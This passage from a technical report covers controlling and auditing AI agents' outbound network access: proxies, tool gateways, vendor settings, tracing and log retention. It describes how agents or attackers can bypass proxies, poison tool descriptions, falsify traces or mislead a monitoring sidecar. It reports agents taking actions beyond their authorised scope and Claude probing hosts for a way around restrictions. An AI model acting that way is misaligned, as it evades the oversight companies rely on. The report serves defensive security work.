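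The address behind a host name can also change between the check and the connection. Before connecting, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks up each host name and blocks any that resolve to private addresses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. It recommends also enforcing limits at a lower layer of the network if an attacker might control the name server.

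### Proxies with and without decryption

An ordinary forward proxy relays encrypted data without decrypting it. It can check only the host name supplied by the program against the allowlist. Anthropic warns that software can sometimes exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list.

To read the request itself, a proxy has to present its own certificate in place of the destination's, so the agent's machine must trust a certificate authority that the company controls. The proxy decrypts the request, checks it and encrypts it again for the destination. The company can then enforce rules about methods and paths, such as read-only access to GitHub. It can also keep passwords away from the agent, as OpenShell's proxy does.

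The company has to install and renew the certificates on every machine, and a few programs will reject them. The proxy also handles customer records and passwords in readable form, so a break-in there could be worse than a break-in at any one agent. The company can limit this exposure by decrypting only the agents' traffic and leaving out destinations where a rule based on the host name is enough.

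Neither kind of proxy helps if the agent can go around it. Some programs ignore the proxy address in their settings and connect directly. Anthropic gives Node's standard web-request function as an example. The firewall therefore has to drop all outbound traffic that doesn't go through the proxy.

An article from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a small working example in which the OpenClaw agent, a local model, a proxy and a log collector ran on one machine. Firewall rules dropped all outbound traffic that didn't go through the proxy, which permitted only nginx.org and duckduckgo.com. The author notes that the proxy can't detect the agent's intent and is one more component to secure. The example shows that a company can restrict an agent's connections with free and widely used software, but the author didn't test the setup against an attacker.

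### Tool gateways, and why tool servers need their own rules

A tool gateway receives each call an agent makes before the tool server does. It can base a decision on the call's arguments, which often determine whether the call is harmful. In an example from Narasimha, an agent that manages company systems has a tool for changing how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to five may be routine, but setting it to zero shuts the program down.

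In Narasimha's design, the gateway passes the agent's identity, the user, the tool and the arguments to a policy engine. The engine refuses a setting of zero, permits reads within the agent's own area, and holds disruptive changes to live systems until a person approves that exact call. Kubernetes applies an overlapping rule in case a request bypasses the gateway. The gateway also stores a fingerprint of each tool's description at approval and blocks the server if the description changes. This check would catch new instructions hidden in the description, but not a change to the server's code alone.

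A gateway can't control what a tool server does after it accepts a call. When the invoice agent uses the payment tool, the agent connects only to the tool server. The server then opens a second connection to the finance system, with its own credentials and perhaps from another machine. The agent's network policy covers only the first connection. If the server can reach the whole internet and offers a function that accepts any web address, the agent can reach the whole internet through it. The Ethane paper calls this relay problem hard to solve.

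Many companies also use tool servers written by outside developers. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 7.2% had conventional vulnerabilities and 5.5% had tool poisoning, meaning malicious instructions in a tool's description. Each server should therefore have its own identity, narrow credentials and default-deny policy. The payment server needs to reach the finance host and probably nothing else. If another company runs the tool server, the customer can only limit the data and credentials it gives the server, not where the server connects.

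### Agents on the company's own infrastructure

A company that runs its own agents controls every enforcement point in the table except the far end of the connection. For agents in a cloud, Anthropic recommends a private network with no route to the internet, a firewall that permits connections only to a proxy, and a proxy that checks destinations, adds credentials and records the traffic. The firewall doesn't need to recognise an agent to block it, and it keeps working even if somebody forgets to apply a policy to a new container.

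The proxy must be able to identify which agent is calling. If 20 agents share one network address and none has to identify itself, the proxy can apply only one list to all of them, which has the same drawback as a company-wide list. To stop an agent from reading an internal payroll database, the company also needs a policy inside the network or a restriction on the database account.

In most of these designs, the connection to the model provider stays open, which Narasimha lists as a remaining risk. The three large cloud companies offer private links to their hosted models, so traffic avoids the public internet, but the provider still receives whatever is in the agent's context. Running the model on the organisation's own machines would avoid this, but it is expensive and usually means using a weaker model.

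A company that can't afford all of these controls should start with the firewall block and the proxy, since they also cover programs that nobody anticipated. A tool gateway becomes worth its upkeep when agents gain tools that can change or delete things. This order is a judgement, because there is little evidence comparing the options. Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks stopped or of slowdowns. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of coding agents and related systems, and found that none of the five on isolation or the six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark.

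### Coding agents on staff laptops

An agent on a laptop may have the employee's access to files and accounts. The laptop is often used at home or in a hotel, where the office firewall applies only if the laptop's traffic goes through the company's network. The employee may also have administrator rights on the machine. Companies therefore depend heavily on settings inside the agent that users can't override. The table compares OpenAI's Codex, as documented in June 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Code, as documented in October and November.

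| Control | OpenAI Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Network access for commands by default | Off | Not restricted by the sandbox, which is off |
| Domain list that only administrators can extend | Yes, for commands with network access | Yes, for commands in the sandbox |
| Approved list of tool servers | Yes | Yes |
| Web search and fetching | Administrators can require cached search results or turn search off | Separate permission rules |
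| What happens if the protection can't load | Codex runs without the policy delivered from the cloud | Commands run without the sandbox, unless the administrator forbids it |

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that Codex fetches the company's cloud policy on a "best-effort basis". If the fetch fails and the laptop has no valid stored copy, Codex continues without the policy. An administrator can avoid relying on the fetch by also installing the policy as a file on each machine, or through the company's laptop management software.

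In Claude Code, a list of approved domains doesn't restrict commands until someone turns on the sandbox. The administrator should also make the program refuse to start without the sandbox and prevent it from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, the system's built-in Linux environment. For tool servers, Anthropic documents a setting that makes the company's list of approved servers the only valid one, but if the administrator turns it on without supplying a list, every server that the company hasn't specifically denied will normally load.

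OpenAI's configuration for its own staff is an example of a short list. OpenAI says the configuration automatically permits Microsoft's login host and OpenAI's own domains, blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can post text, and allows only cached web search. With cached search, Codex reads results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching the live page, which reduces the agent's exposure to newly planted instructions. The search also doesn't send a request to the website's owner, although OpenAI still receives the query.

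A limit enforced by the agent's own software can fail because of a bug in that software. Rashidi reports that contestants at the hacking competition Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The competition's rules required an attack through ordinary use and excluded modes with the protections switched off. Such vulnerabilities are a good reason to add a boundary that the agent's maker doesn't control. For example, Docker sells a sandbox that runs the agent in a small virtual machine, blocks connections that don't use web protocols, and sends the rest through a proxy that checks domains but not contents.

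Sending laptop traffic through the company's proxy also helps, but it leaves some gaps. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reads its proxy variables from the shell at start-up, so a running session doesn't pick up later changes. Anthropic's *Network proxy* says that some traffic from one edition of Claude Desktop doesn't go through the proxy. A company with very sensitive code may prefer to have developers run their agents on remote machines inside its own network. The laptop then serves mainly as a screen and keyboard, and the company can use the stronger controls it applies to its other agents.

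### Agents hosted by a supplier

When a supplier hosts the agent, the agent's requests to outside services go straight from the supplier's data centre to the destination, so they never pass through the customer's firewall. The firewall may carry the employee's instruction and the agent's answer, but for a task scheduled to run overnight it may carry nothing. The customer therefore has to enforce its rule through the supplier's settings, which differ even between products from the same company.

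OpenAI's cloud version of Codex works in two phases, with sensible default limits on what the agent can access. The set-up phase has network access so that it can install software. The agent phase has no internet access unless the customer turns it on for that environment, either fully or for a list of domains. OpenAI also removes any passwords configured for the environment before the agent phase begins.

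Anthropic's products take their policies from several places. A Claude Code session on Anthropic's machines does not read the policy file on the employee's laptop and uses settings that the company's administrator enters online. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, never fetches those settings. A Cowork session on the user's own computer reads the laptop's policy by default, but a remote session runs on Anthropic's machines, where Anthropic says there is no device policy to read. Installing a policy on every laptop therefore does not cover remote sessions of either product.

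Anthropic says Cowork is on by default for Team and Enterprise customers, but an account owner can disable it. PromptArmor, a security company, describes two more organisation settings for Claude: a switch for network access from the hosted code sandbox, and a list of domains the sandbox may reach. Web search has its own switch, so an administrator who restricts the sandbox should check that too.

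Customers of Microsoft's hosted Foundry agents set outbound rules in the policy attached to each agent. Microsoft also announced tools in October to monitor risky agents and restrict their access, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track*. In the Amazon Web Services guide to controlling agents' domains, the customer instead routes the agent's traffic through a firewall in its own private network on AWS. This is more work than filling in a list on a settings page, but the customer can inspect the firewall's configuration and keep its records.

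Organisations can easily set a restriction in the wrong place. In *Network team allowlist*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, a customer tried to restrict the company's cloud agents with a local settings file. According to the reply, the file didn't apply because these agents run on Cursor's virtual machines, and the team needed to use a setting in the online dashboard. The customer's screenshot showed that setting at "Allow all network access". The simplest way to catch such a mistake is to put a web page on a host that isn't on the allowlist, ask the agent to fetch it, and check whether a request arrives.

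A customer's own network can still control which supplier accounts employees use. A company proxy can add a label to every request to Claude that names the organisation's approved accounts, which stops staff from using personal accounts in the office. Anthropic requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic and overwrite any such label already on the request. The measure reduces shadow AI, but it doesn't limit what an approved agent contacts from Anthropic's machines.

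Customers also control access to their own systems. The manufacturer in the earlier example could give a hosted purchasing agent an account that can only read delivery dates. It could also accept that account's logins only from the supplier's published addresses, but agents belonging to the supplier's other customers may use the same addresses, so the narrow account is the more important protection.

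### The Chicago design

Most of these controls apply fixed rules, so they can't detect when a permitted request doesn't fit the task. Rashidi describes a study of about 7,500 runs that measured how often coding agents took actions nobody had requested. On Claude Code, the rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed a sentence stating the authorised scope. Each of these actions was within the agent's permissions, so a rule that checked only permissions would have allowed it.

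In August 2026, Tran and colleagues at the University of Chicago proposed a way to combine fixed rules with contextual judgement. In their design, the company keeps its policies, data labels and risk thresholds in a control plane, a central service out of the agents' reach. The control plane sends these to a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside each agent and intercepts its tool calls, network requests, file access and messages to other agents.

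The sidecar first decides which kind of check each action needs. If a fixed rule is enough, as when a host isn't on the agent's list, the sidecar applies it at once. If the answer depends on context, the sidecar collects the user's intent, the current task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions, and compares the request with a policy about appropriate use. It can then allow the action, deny it, remove part of the data or ask a person. It records every decision, whichever check it used.

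The contextual policies draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that a transfer of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a clinic may properly tell a pharmacy about a patient's allergy. In the restaurant-booking example, a sidecar might let a nut allergy through, because the kitchen needs to know about it, but remove the diagnosis in the same record.

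The paper presents a reference design and reports no measurements. It also acknowledges several limits:

- An attacker who controls the agent may supply false context and so persuade the sidecar to approve a bad request.
- The sidecar can't control what an outside service does with data after receiving it.
- The design checks what an agent sends but not what it receives.
- Nobody has settled how to write contextual policies that are precise enough to audit, or how to keep an agent's role up to date as its work changes.
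- The step that sorts requests by risk is itself an open research problem.

Tran and colleagues criticise earlier defences for letting a model apply privacy norms, because models are unpredictable and attackers can manipulate them. They propose turning the norms into checks that software can execute. But their control plane also distributes a list of "approved models for semantic evaluation", so a model would apparently still make some of the hard decisions. Using a second model that the agent can't alter is better than letting the agent judge itself. But attackers can still manipulate that model in some of the same ways, so a company shouldn't let it override a denial from a fixed rule.

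Agent-Sentry, a system in Rashidi's review, combines a classifier trained on normal sequences of actions, fixed checks on sensitive values, and a language model that reviews only ambiguous cases. In two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of legitimate runs proceed. At that rate, an agent handling 200 invoices a day in separate runs would be wrongly blocked about ten times. The Open Agent Passport uses only fixed rules, which it applies before each tool call. Under a strict policy, it reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. The systems were tested differently, so these figures don't show which is better, but they suggest using fixed rules wherever a company can state them and keeping contextual review for the rest.

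### Leaks through approved destinations

An allowlist reduces the number of places that can receive a leak, but it can't stop an agent from sending too much to an approved destination, such as payroll data to the invoice agent's vendor host. This is the main objection to allowlists, and it is stronger for hosts such as GitHub and Telegram, where an attacker can open an account to collect the data. Companies have three main ways to reduce what agents send to approved destinations.

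**Content inspection** uses a decrypting proxy or a tool gateway to search outgoing requests for card numbers, passwords or the names of secret projects. It works well for data with a fixed format but badly for meaning, because an agent can summarise a confidential plan without repeating any of its phrases. A language model can catch more of these cases, but it adds delay and mistakenly blocks more requests.

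The only paper on outbound network control in Rashidi's review tests a subtler approach, adjusting the level of detail an agent shares to suit the task. A scheduling agent might tell an outside service that Tuesday afternoon is free without mentioning that the morning's appointment is at a clinic. Across hundreds of simulations, the paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks and no loss in task performance. This is encouraging, but it is a single study and was done only in simulation.

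**Data labels.** A company can attach a label such as "payroll" to data at its source and forbid any transfer of payroll data to vendors. When a model reads several documents and writes something new, software can't reliably tell which document influenced which sentence, so the safe course is to give the output every label in the model's context. An agent that opened one payroll file in the morning might then be unable to email a vendor in the afternoon.

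Keeping contexts separate makes labels more practical. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs and recording where each piece came from. Narasimha points to CaMeL, a research design in which one component reads untrusted text and another plans actions, while an interpreter tracks what each piece of data may be used for. Labels also depend on someone having classified the data correctly, and many companies have large stores of files that nobody has classified.

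Narrower credentials limit the data an agent can leak. If the invoice agent's account has no access to payroll, the company doesn't have to detect payroll data in what the agent sends out. When an agent works for a particular user, Narasimha recommends a temporary credential that identifies both the agent and the user and permits only what both are allowed to do. Tools can also remove personal details before returning a result, which keeps those details out of the agent's context and away from the model provider.

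Credentials can also restrict which accounts receive data. A proxy that adds the company's own GitHub key to a request, and removes any other key, prevents the agent from logging in to an attacker's account. The company's key also needs narrow permissions, since a key that can create public projects would still allow a leak.

Narrower credentials are the best of the three to start with, because they work regardless of how the agent phrases a request. They don't help when the task needs both the sensitive data and the outside recipient. An agent that negotiates with a supplier must know the company's highest acceptable price and write to the supplier, so no choice of accounts or hosts will prevent it from revealing the figure. For such tasks, the company can have a person review each message before it is sent, or have the agent draft the offer and an employee send it.

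## What to log when an agent makes an outbound request

Suppose an analyst learns that the invoice agent tried to upload a file to an unfamiliar website. To work out whether this was an attack, a mistake or a bad link in a document, the analyst needs answers to these questions:

- Which agent made the request?
- For whom was it working?
- What task was it doing?
- What did it send, and where?
- Which rule applied?
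- Who had approved that rule?

Most companies have some of this information, but in systems that nobody has connected. Sure (2026) calls this "fragmented observability" in *AGL-1*, a proposed model for governing AI in large companies. In one of Sure's hypothetical examples, a customer-support agent may consult an outdated policy or call a tool with wider permissions than those of the employee it works for. The model may have followed its instructions exactly, but nobody can work out from the logs what happened.

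### What a network log and an agent trace leave out

The proxy's log entry for the upload attempt records the time, the requesting machine's address, the requested host and the proxy's refusal. The log covers every program whose traffic passes through the proxy, including any script the agent has just written. But the entry doesn't identify the user or the task. If several agents share a network address and don't identify themselves, it also doesn't show which of them made the request.

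An agent trace is the runtime's record of one task, divided into steps called spans, such as a call to the model or a tool. For example, a trace would show that an employee asked the agent to match an invoice to an order, and that the agent read a document and then called its upload tool. It may not include the host that the tool tried to reach, and it normally omits connections that a script or tool server opened by itself. An attacker who controls the agent's machine may also be able to falsify the trace.

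Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, explains that a program called a sampler uses a few fields available at the start of each step to decide whether to keep a trace. Sampling is fine for measuring how fast an agent runs, but it is a poor basis for an investigation because the discarded traces may include the relevant one.

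The approver's name is usually in the policy repository or the exception form, not in either log, so the record of a request has to include the policy's version number for anyone to find the name.

### Joining the two with a shared identifier

The usual way to connect these records is a trace identifier, a long random number that the runtime creates at the start of a task. The runtime passes it to each tool, and the tool adds it to its web requests in a standard header called "traceparent". The header also identifies the step that sent the request. If the proxy copies the header into its log, an analyst can search for the trace identifier and find both the blocked connection and the conversation that led to it.

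In CNCF's small working example, the OpenClaw agent ran behind an nginx proxy that produced one span for each request. The spans were in the same format as other monitoring data, so that staff could link a user's interaction to the outside calls the agent made for that user.

Encryption makes it harder to match the proxy's records to the agent's, because a proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can't read the identifier in the request header. The company can decrypt the agents' traffic, or have each tool repeat the identifier in its opening message to the proxy, though many programs would need changes to do this. Otherwise the analyst has to match records by agent, host and time, which works for an agent that makes a few requests a minute but not for one that opens 50 connections at once. A decrypting proxy should remove the identifier before it forwards a request to an outside company, because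 the fields sent with it may contain details such as a user number.

The two logs won't match one to one even when everything works. Holloran recommends that one span cover a whole model call, including automatic retries, so a single span may correspond to three connections in the proxy's log. A connection with no trace deserves more attention because it may come from a script, a tool that nobody has set up to send traces, or an unapproved program.

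The proxy should identify the agent by its login credentials and use the trace identifier only to find related records, because a compromised agent could leave the identifier out or copy one from an earlier task.

### How far OpenTelemetry supports this

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for traces and other monitoring data. Its conventions for generative AI standardise the names of the fields in an agent trace so tools from different companies can read them. The table compares the analyst's questions with the fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

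| Question | Standard field |
|---|---|
| Which agent? | Identifier, name and version |
| For whom? | None |
| What task? | Conversation identifier, with the messages themselves optional |
| What did it send? | The arguments of the tool call, also optional |
| Where? | The address of the model's server, but not of the tool's destination |
| Which rule, and who approved it? | None |

The gaps make sense if the fields are meant for developers. TinyFish points out that the agent fields identify which software ran, which a developer needs to trace a failure to a particular version. An auditor also wants to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints. A company can add its own fields for the user and the policy decision, but other companies' tools won't automatically recognise them. General network monitoring can supply the destination if the tool supports it.

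According to Holloran, the setting that controls the optional fields defaults to "NO_CONTENT", so unless a company changes it, the trace will contain no prompts or tool arguments. This protects privacy, but the trace won't show what the agent tried to send.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Holloran found them all still marked "Development" on 4 December, so field names can change. Adopting them now is reasonable if each record includes the version of the conventions it follows. Otherwise, a search for an old field name may silently miss newer records.

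A standard name also doesn't produce any data, because, as Wang notes, the spans appear only if the agent's software emits them. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) acknowledges that adding this instrumentation to each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work, with engineers reviewing the result.

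### One complete record

The table below is an illustrative record of the invoice agent's failed upload. The company has assembled it from the proxy's log, the agent trace and the policy repository.

| Field | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22.418 UTC | Proxy |
| Agent | invoice-agent, version 3.2 | Proxy login, with the version from the trace |
| Parent agent | None | Trace |
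| User | U-2207 | Trace |
| Session | S-81c4, matching invoice 4471 to its order | Trace |
| Tool call | Call 19, upload_file | Trace |
| Trace identifier | 7d3f09b2c64e4a1886f05be1d92c7a30 | Trace and proxy |
| Destination | uploads.example.net, port 443 | Proxy |
| Method | POST | Trace |
| Bytes sent | 0, from a file of 48,210 bytes | Proxy, with the file size from the trace |
| Data label | Supplier confidential | Trace |
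| Policy version | Invoice agent policy, version 14, in enforced mode | Proxy |
| Decision | Denied, because no rule allows this host | Proxy |
| Policy approver | Head of finance, 12 November 2026 | Policy repository |

**Time.** All systems should use the same time zone and regularly correct their clocks. If the proxy's clock is ten seconds slow, the upload may appear to come before the agent read the document that prompted it.

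**Agent, parent agent and user.** The log records the agent's name, which can be used to look up its owner in the agent inventory. If another agent started this one, the parent field identifies it. The user is recorded as a code to protect their privacy.

**Session and tool call.** The session shows what the employee asked for. The tool call number lets the analyst find call 18, in which the agent read the document with the link. The trace identifier connects both to the proxy's log.

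**Destination and method.** POST indicates the agent was trying to submit something. The proxy refused the connection before the tool sent its request, so the method has to come from the trace.

A **bytes sent** value of zero means that none of the file reached the website. In observe-only mode, the value would be at least 48,210 and the decision would read "would have denied", so the record should also include the mode.

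**Data label.** The label helps the analyst decide how urgent the case is. A file that nobody has classified should have the label "unknown", because an analyst could mistake a blank for "harmless".

Each record should include the **policy version, decision and approver**. The policy may have changed by the time anyone investigates, so a record with only the policy's name could lead investigators to the wrong rules. The decision should be logged with its reason. Sure includes the identity of the user or agent, the decision and a reason code in the minimum evidence for an agent's document searches, and network requests need the same. The approver's name matters most for permitted requests because it shows who accepted the risk.

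Permitted requests need records as complete as this one. A company that logs only denials has no evidence about leaks through approved destinations.

### Sub-agents and tools outside the monitored boundary

If the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to check an exchange rate, the sub-agent needs its own identity, because the proxy can't distinguish their requests if they share a login. The sub-agent's records should name both the parent and the original user, and carry the same trace identifier as the parent's records. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance recommends one audit log for all interactions between agents, because an error may result from a chain of small decisions that can't be explained from any single agent's log.

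The Model Context Protocol project has finalised how tool servers take part in a trace. A tool call carries the trace identifier in a field called "_meta", under the same name as the web header. Some software already does this, including a Docker package listed on pkg.go.dev (2026), a directory of code for the Go programming language. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* proposes documenting the same practice for a related protocol that connects agents to programs such as code editors.

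When the payment server receives a tool call, it has to copy the identifier into its own request to the finance system, and the company has to log that second connection. The runtime can pass the identifier to a script through an environment variable, a setting that a program inherits from whatever started it, but in 2026 OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise this method. The model would also have to write the script so that its requests include the identifier.

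When another company runs the tool server, the customer's trace may end at the call. The customer can record the arguments and the reply, and mark the rest as unmonitored so the record doesn't look complete. If the tool works on one of the customer's own systems, such as its finance system, that system's access log will show what the tool did there.

Suppliers of hosted agents may also export the agents' traces. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic launched trace export in public beta in October, for its managed agents among other products. The traces help customers whose own firewalls never handle the agent's traffic, but the supplier produces them, and these customers have no independent network log to compare them with.

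### How much to keep

If a company has 500 agents that each make 2,000 outbound requests a day, they make one million requests a day in total. A record like the one above might take up 1.5 KB. The company also has to decide whether to keep the body (the content) of each request, assumed here to average 200 KB.

| What the company keeps | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 1.5 GB | 270 GB |
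| Bodies only | 200 GB | 36 TB |
| Records, and bodies for 1% of requests | 3.5 GB | 630 GB |

Half a year of records would fit on an ordinary laptop. The bodies would take up about 133 times as much space, or 36 TB, and a proxy can store them only if it decrypts the traffic. A large company could afford that much storage, but it would be creating a second copy of everything its agents send, including customer records, and a thief could get all of it by breaking into one place.

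If the invoice agent sends 40 KB to the vendor host, an investigator can tell whether it was an invoice or part of the payroll only from the request body, not from the record. A company could keep all bodies for seven days, which takes 1.4 TB, then delete them unless an investigator asks to hold them. That helps only if somebody notices the problem within a week. The company could also add to each record a fingerprint of the body, a short code calculated from its content. An investigator could then check whether a known file had left the company, but changing a single character in the file would produce a different fingerprint.

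The average size depends heavily on requests to the model's provider. The runtime sends all the messages so far on every turn, so in a task with 20 turns, a log of request bodies stores the opening message 20 times. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that agent logs can be very large and repetitive, and recommends storage-efficient methods. Saving each message once and noting which turns included it would remove much of the repetition.

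The 180 days are an assumption, and some laws set their own minimum periods. The incidents of 2026 are a reason to keep the small records for longer. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and a company with a 180-day limit would have deleted the relevant records about a month before the discovery. Keeping records for a year takes about 550 GB, which is a modest amount of storage.

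### Protecting the log

An attacker who takes over an agent may try to hide the evidence, so Dehghantanha asks whether investigators can trust the logs afterwards. Agents should have no write access to logs, but the runtime has to send its trace somewhere. The practical solution is a separate collector that accepts new records from the runtime but doesn't let it change or delete old ones. The proxy should send its own records to the collector without routing them through the agent's machine.

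Administrators may still be able to delete anything. A company can use storage that blocks changes until a set date and put it under an account that the platform team doesn't control. It can also number the records and include in each one a fingerprint of the record before it. If somebody removes or edits a record, the numbers or fingerprints will no longer match. An administrator who can rewrite the whole sequence could hide the change, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to another system.

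None of these measures prevents a compromised agent from reporting something false. The joint guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the trace contains three requests to the finance host and the proxy recorded 300, the proxy's count is more likely to be right.

The company also has to decide what happens when the collector fails. The proxy can store records on its own disk for a while. After that, it must block requests or let them through unrecorded. For an agent with access to customer data, blocking is the safer choice, even though a logging fault will then stop the agent's work.

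### Secrets and staff privacy

Logs often contain secrets that nobody meant to record. Kröhling (2026), in *How to Find PII and Secrets in OpenTelemetry Data*, describes a bank that ran a Java program with a password on its command line. OpenTelemetry's monitoring software for Java attached the whole command line to every span in the trace data, so the password went to the bank's monitoring supplier. Kröhling also reports finding tax numbers and access tokens. Kröhling has a commercial interest in the problem, because their company, OllyGarden, looks for such data in customers' systems, but the mechanism is plausible and can occur without an employee being careless.

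Agents add to the problem because their prompts and tool results may include anything the agent has read. It is safest not to record secrets at all. Where that isn't possible, the collector can remove them before the data leaves the company, as Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) describes. Like content inspection at a proxy, automatic removal will miss a medical detail in an ordinary sentence.

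The query string, the part of a web address after the question mark, may contain an access token. Deleting every query string from the log would protect the token but destroy evidence if an agent had leaked data through a web address. One compromise is to log only the query string's length and a fingerprint of it. An analyst couldn't read the string but could still notice an unusually long one.

A log of a research agent's requests could reveal that an employee had been reading about an illness or a trade union. Replacing the employee's name with a code such as U-2207 protects their privacy only if most people who can search the log can't look up the name. The company could keep the list matching codes to names in a separate system, require a stated reason for each lookup, and record who made it. It should also tell staff what it logs and forbid managers to use the log to measure performance.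 Otherwise, some people will move their work to personal accounts, which the company can't log.

The code is a reasonable compromise. Leaving the user out of the record would be simpler, but then nobody could tell whether an employee or an attacker had prompted a harmful request.

### Turning logs into alerts

At one million requests a day, people can't read every log entry, so software has to pick out the records worth reviewing. Three simple rules would catch many of them.

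The software keeps a list of the hosts each agent has contacted and raises an alert when an agent tries to contact a new one. The invoice agent is permitted only two hosts, so it should almost never trigger this alert unless its policy has recently changed. A browsing agent contacts new sites all day, so its alerts should be limited to requests that submit data to new sites.

The software flags unusual volume by comparing how much an agent sends to each host with how much it usually sends there. If the invoice agent normally makes 2,000 requests a day to the vendor host at 1 KB each, it sends 2 MB a day, and an alert set at five times that level would go off at 10 MB. The alert would catch someone copying a large database but miss a 200 KB payroll file, which is only a tenth of a normal day's traffic. Legitimate traffic at the end of a quarter may also set it off.

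A single denied request may just come from a bad link. Five hundred denials for one host probably come from a program that keeps retrying. Ten denials for ten different hosts in five minutes are more worrying, because the agent may be looking for a way around the restriction, as Claude did in the cases Anthropic disclosed in October.

Once most tools send the identifier, a useful fourth rule is to flag any connection with no matching trace. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance adds a rule that takes more interpretation, which is to flag agents whose actions don't match their stated intentions. It also warns that when an attacker works through a trusted agent, the audit log can look legitimate and delay detection. Each request then comes from a known agent and goes to a permitted host, so only a change in the pattern of requests reveals the attacker.

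Alert thresholds have to fit the number of people available to check the alerts. At a million requests a day, flagging one in 1,000 produces 1,000 alerts. At five minutes each, checking them would take 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten analysts. Flagging one in 20,000 would produce 50 alerts and about four hours' work. The company can get closer to 50 by grouping alerts from the same session and ranking them by data label. In the clearest cases, such as a burst of denied requests from an agent with customer data, software can suspend the agent's access before anyone checks the alert. The joint guidance recommends such automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly.

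An absence of log entries should also trigger an alert. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A test program can distinguish the two by requesting a forbidden host every hour. If the denial doesn't appear in the log within a few minutes, either the proxy or the logging has failed.

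Problems recorded in even a complete log go unnoticed until a person or a program compares the log with what the agent was supposed to do, as Anthropic's late discovery of the false police tip showed. Each alert therefore needs a named analyst and a deadline. Someone should also read a random sample of permitted requests each week, because the alert rules cover only the problems expected by the people who wrote them. The security team can test the whole process by having a harmless agent contact a new host without warning the analyst on duty, and timing how long someone takes to ask why.

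## How outbound access is audited, and against which standards and laws

An auditor compares what a company's agents did with what its managers approved, and keeps enough evidence for someone else to repeat the comparison. The auditor should not have written the policies or run the systems. (The observe-only setting that Microsoft calls "Audit" can supply logs for this work, but it isn't an audit.)

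### Design and operation

The invoice agent's policy is well designed if enforcing it as written would limit the agent to the finance and vendor hosts. An auditor can judge that in an afternoon by reading the policy and following one request through the proxy. Checking that the policy worked all year requires evidence from the whole period, because an engineer may have switched it off for a week in August. A proxy can also enforce a badly designed policy without fault every day, for example one that allows connections to a messaging service where anyone can open an account.

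Accountants make the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, which many software suppliers give to their customers. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, commonly six or twelve months. A customer with only a Type 1 report therefore knows very little about how the controls performed after that date.

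The US standards agency NIST updated SP 800-53A, its manual for assessing security controls, in August 2025 (NIST, 2025). The manual's three assessment methods are examining records, interviewing staff and testing the mechanism itself. Interviews are the weakest of these for judging whether a control worked throughout a period, since people tend to describe the procedure and forget the times they skipped it.

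Suppose an internal auditor examines the invoice agent for the six months from 1 June to 30 November 2026. The company and its figures are invented.

### Testing whether the inventory is complete

The auditor starts with a dated export of the agent inventory. The entry for the invoice agent should list its owner, deputy, purpose, policy, two hosts and the accounts it uses. The auditor can check a sample of entries for accuracy, but this won't reveal agents missing from the inventory. To test completeness, the auditor has to use records that other people keep for other reasons.

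| Source | What to match against the inventory | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Every machine or login that contacted a model provider | Agents on a supplier's servers, and laptops used outside the company network |
| Billing | Every model key and agent subscription, including those in expense claims | Free accounts, and agents bundled with other software |
| Credentials | Every service account, token and connected app | Agents that sign in as an employee, or that share another agent's login |

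The inventory lists 40 agents, and the three sources show nine programs or accounts that it doesn't include. After a week of questions, four turn out to be test copies of listed agents, two to be ordinary programs that send text to a model but can't choose actions, and three to be unlisted agents.

One of the three is a second invoice agent, which a contractor set up in July to try a newer model. It uses the first agent's finance login, so the list of accounts showed nothing odd. It runs on a rented cloud machine, so its traffic never reached the company's proxy. The auditor found it through the $14 a month the company paid for its model key.

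The evidence from this step is the three exports, the worksheet that matches them to the inventory, and an explanation for each of the nine. The finding is ungoverned access to payment records, which is serious even if the second agent did nothing wrong. The auditor should also look for listed agents with no traffic, bills or logins for months. These agents are probably no longer in use, but their keys may still work.

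An employee's own agent, on a personal account and a home network, would escape all three comparisons.

### Rule changes and expired exceptions

To sample rule changes, the auditor needs a full list of them from the enforcement point's change history. A list drawn from the approval forms would omit any change that nobody approved.

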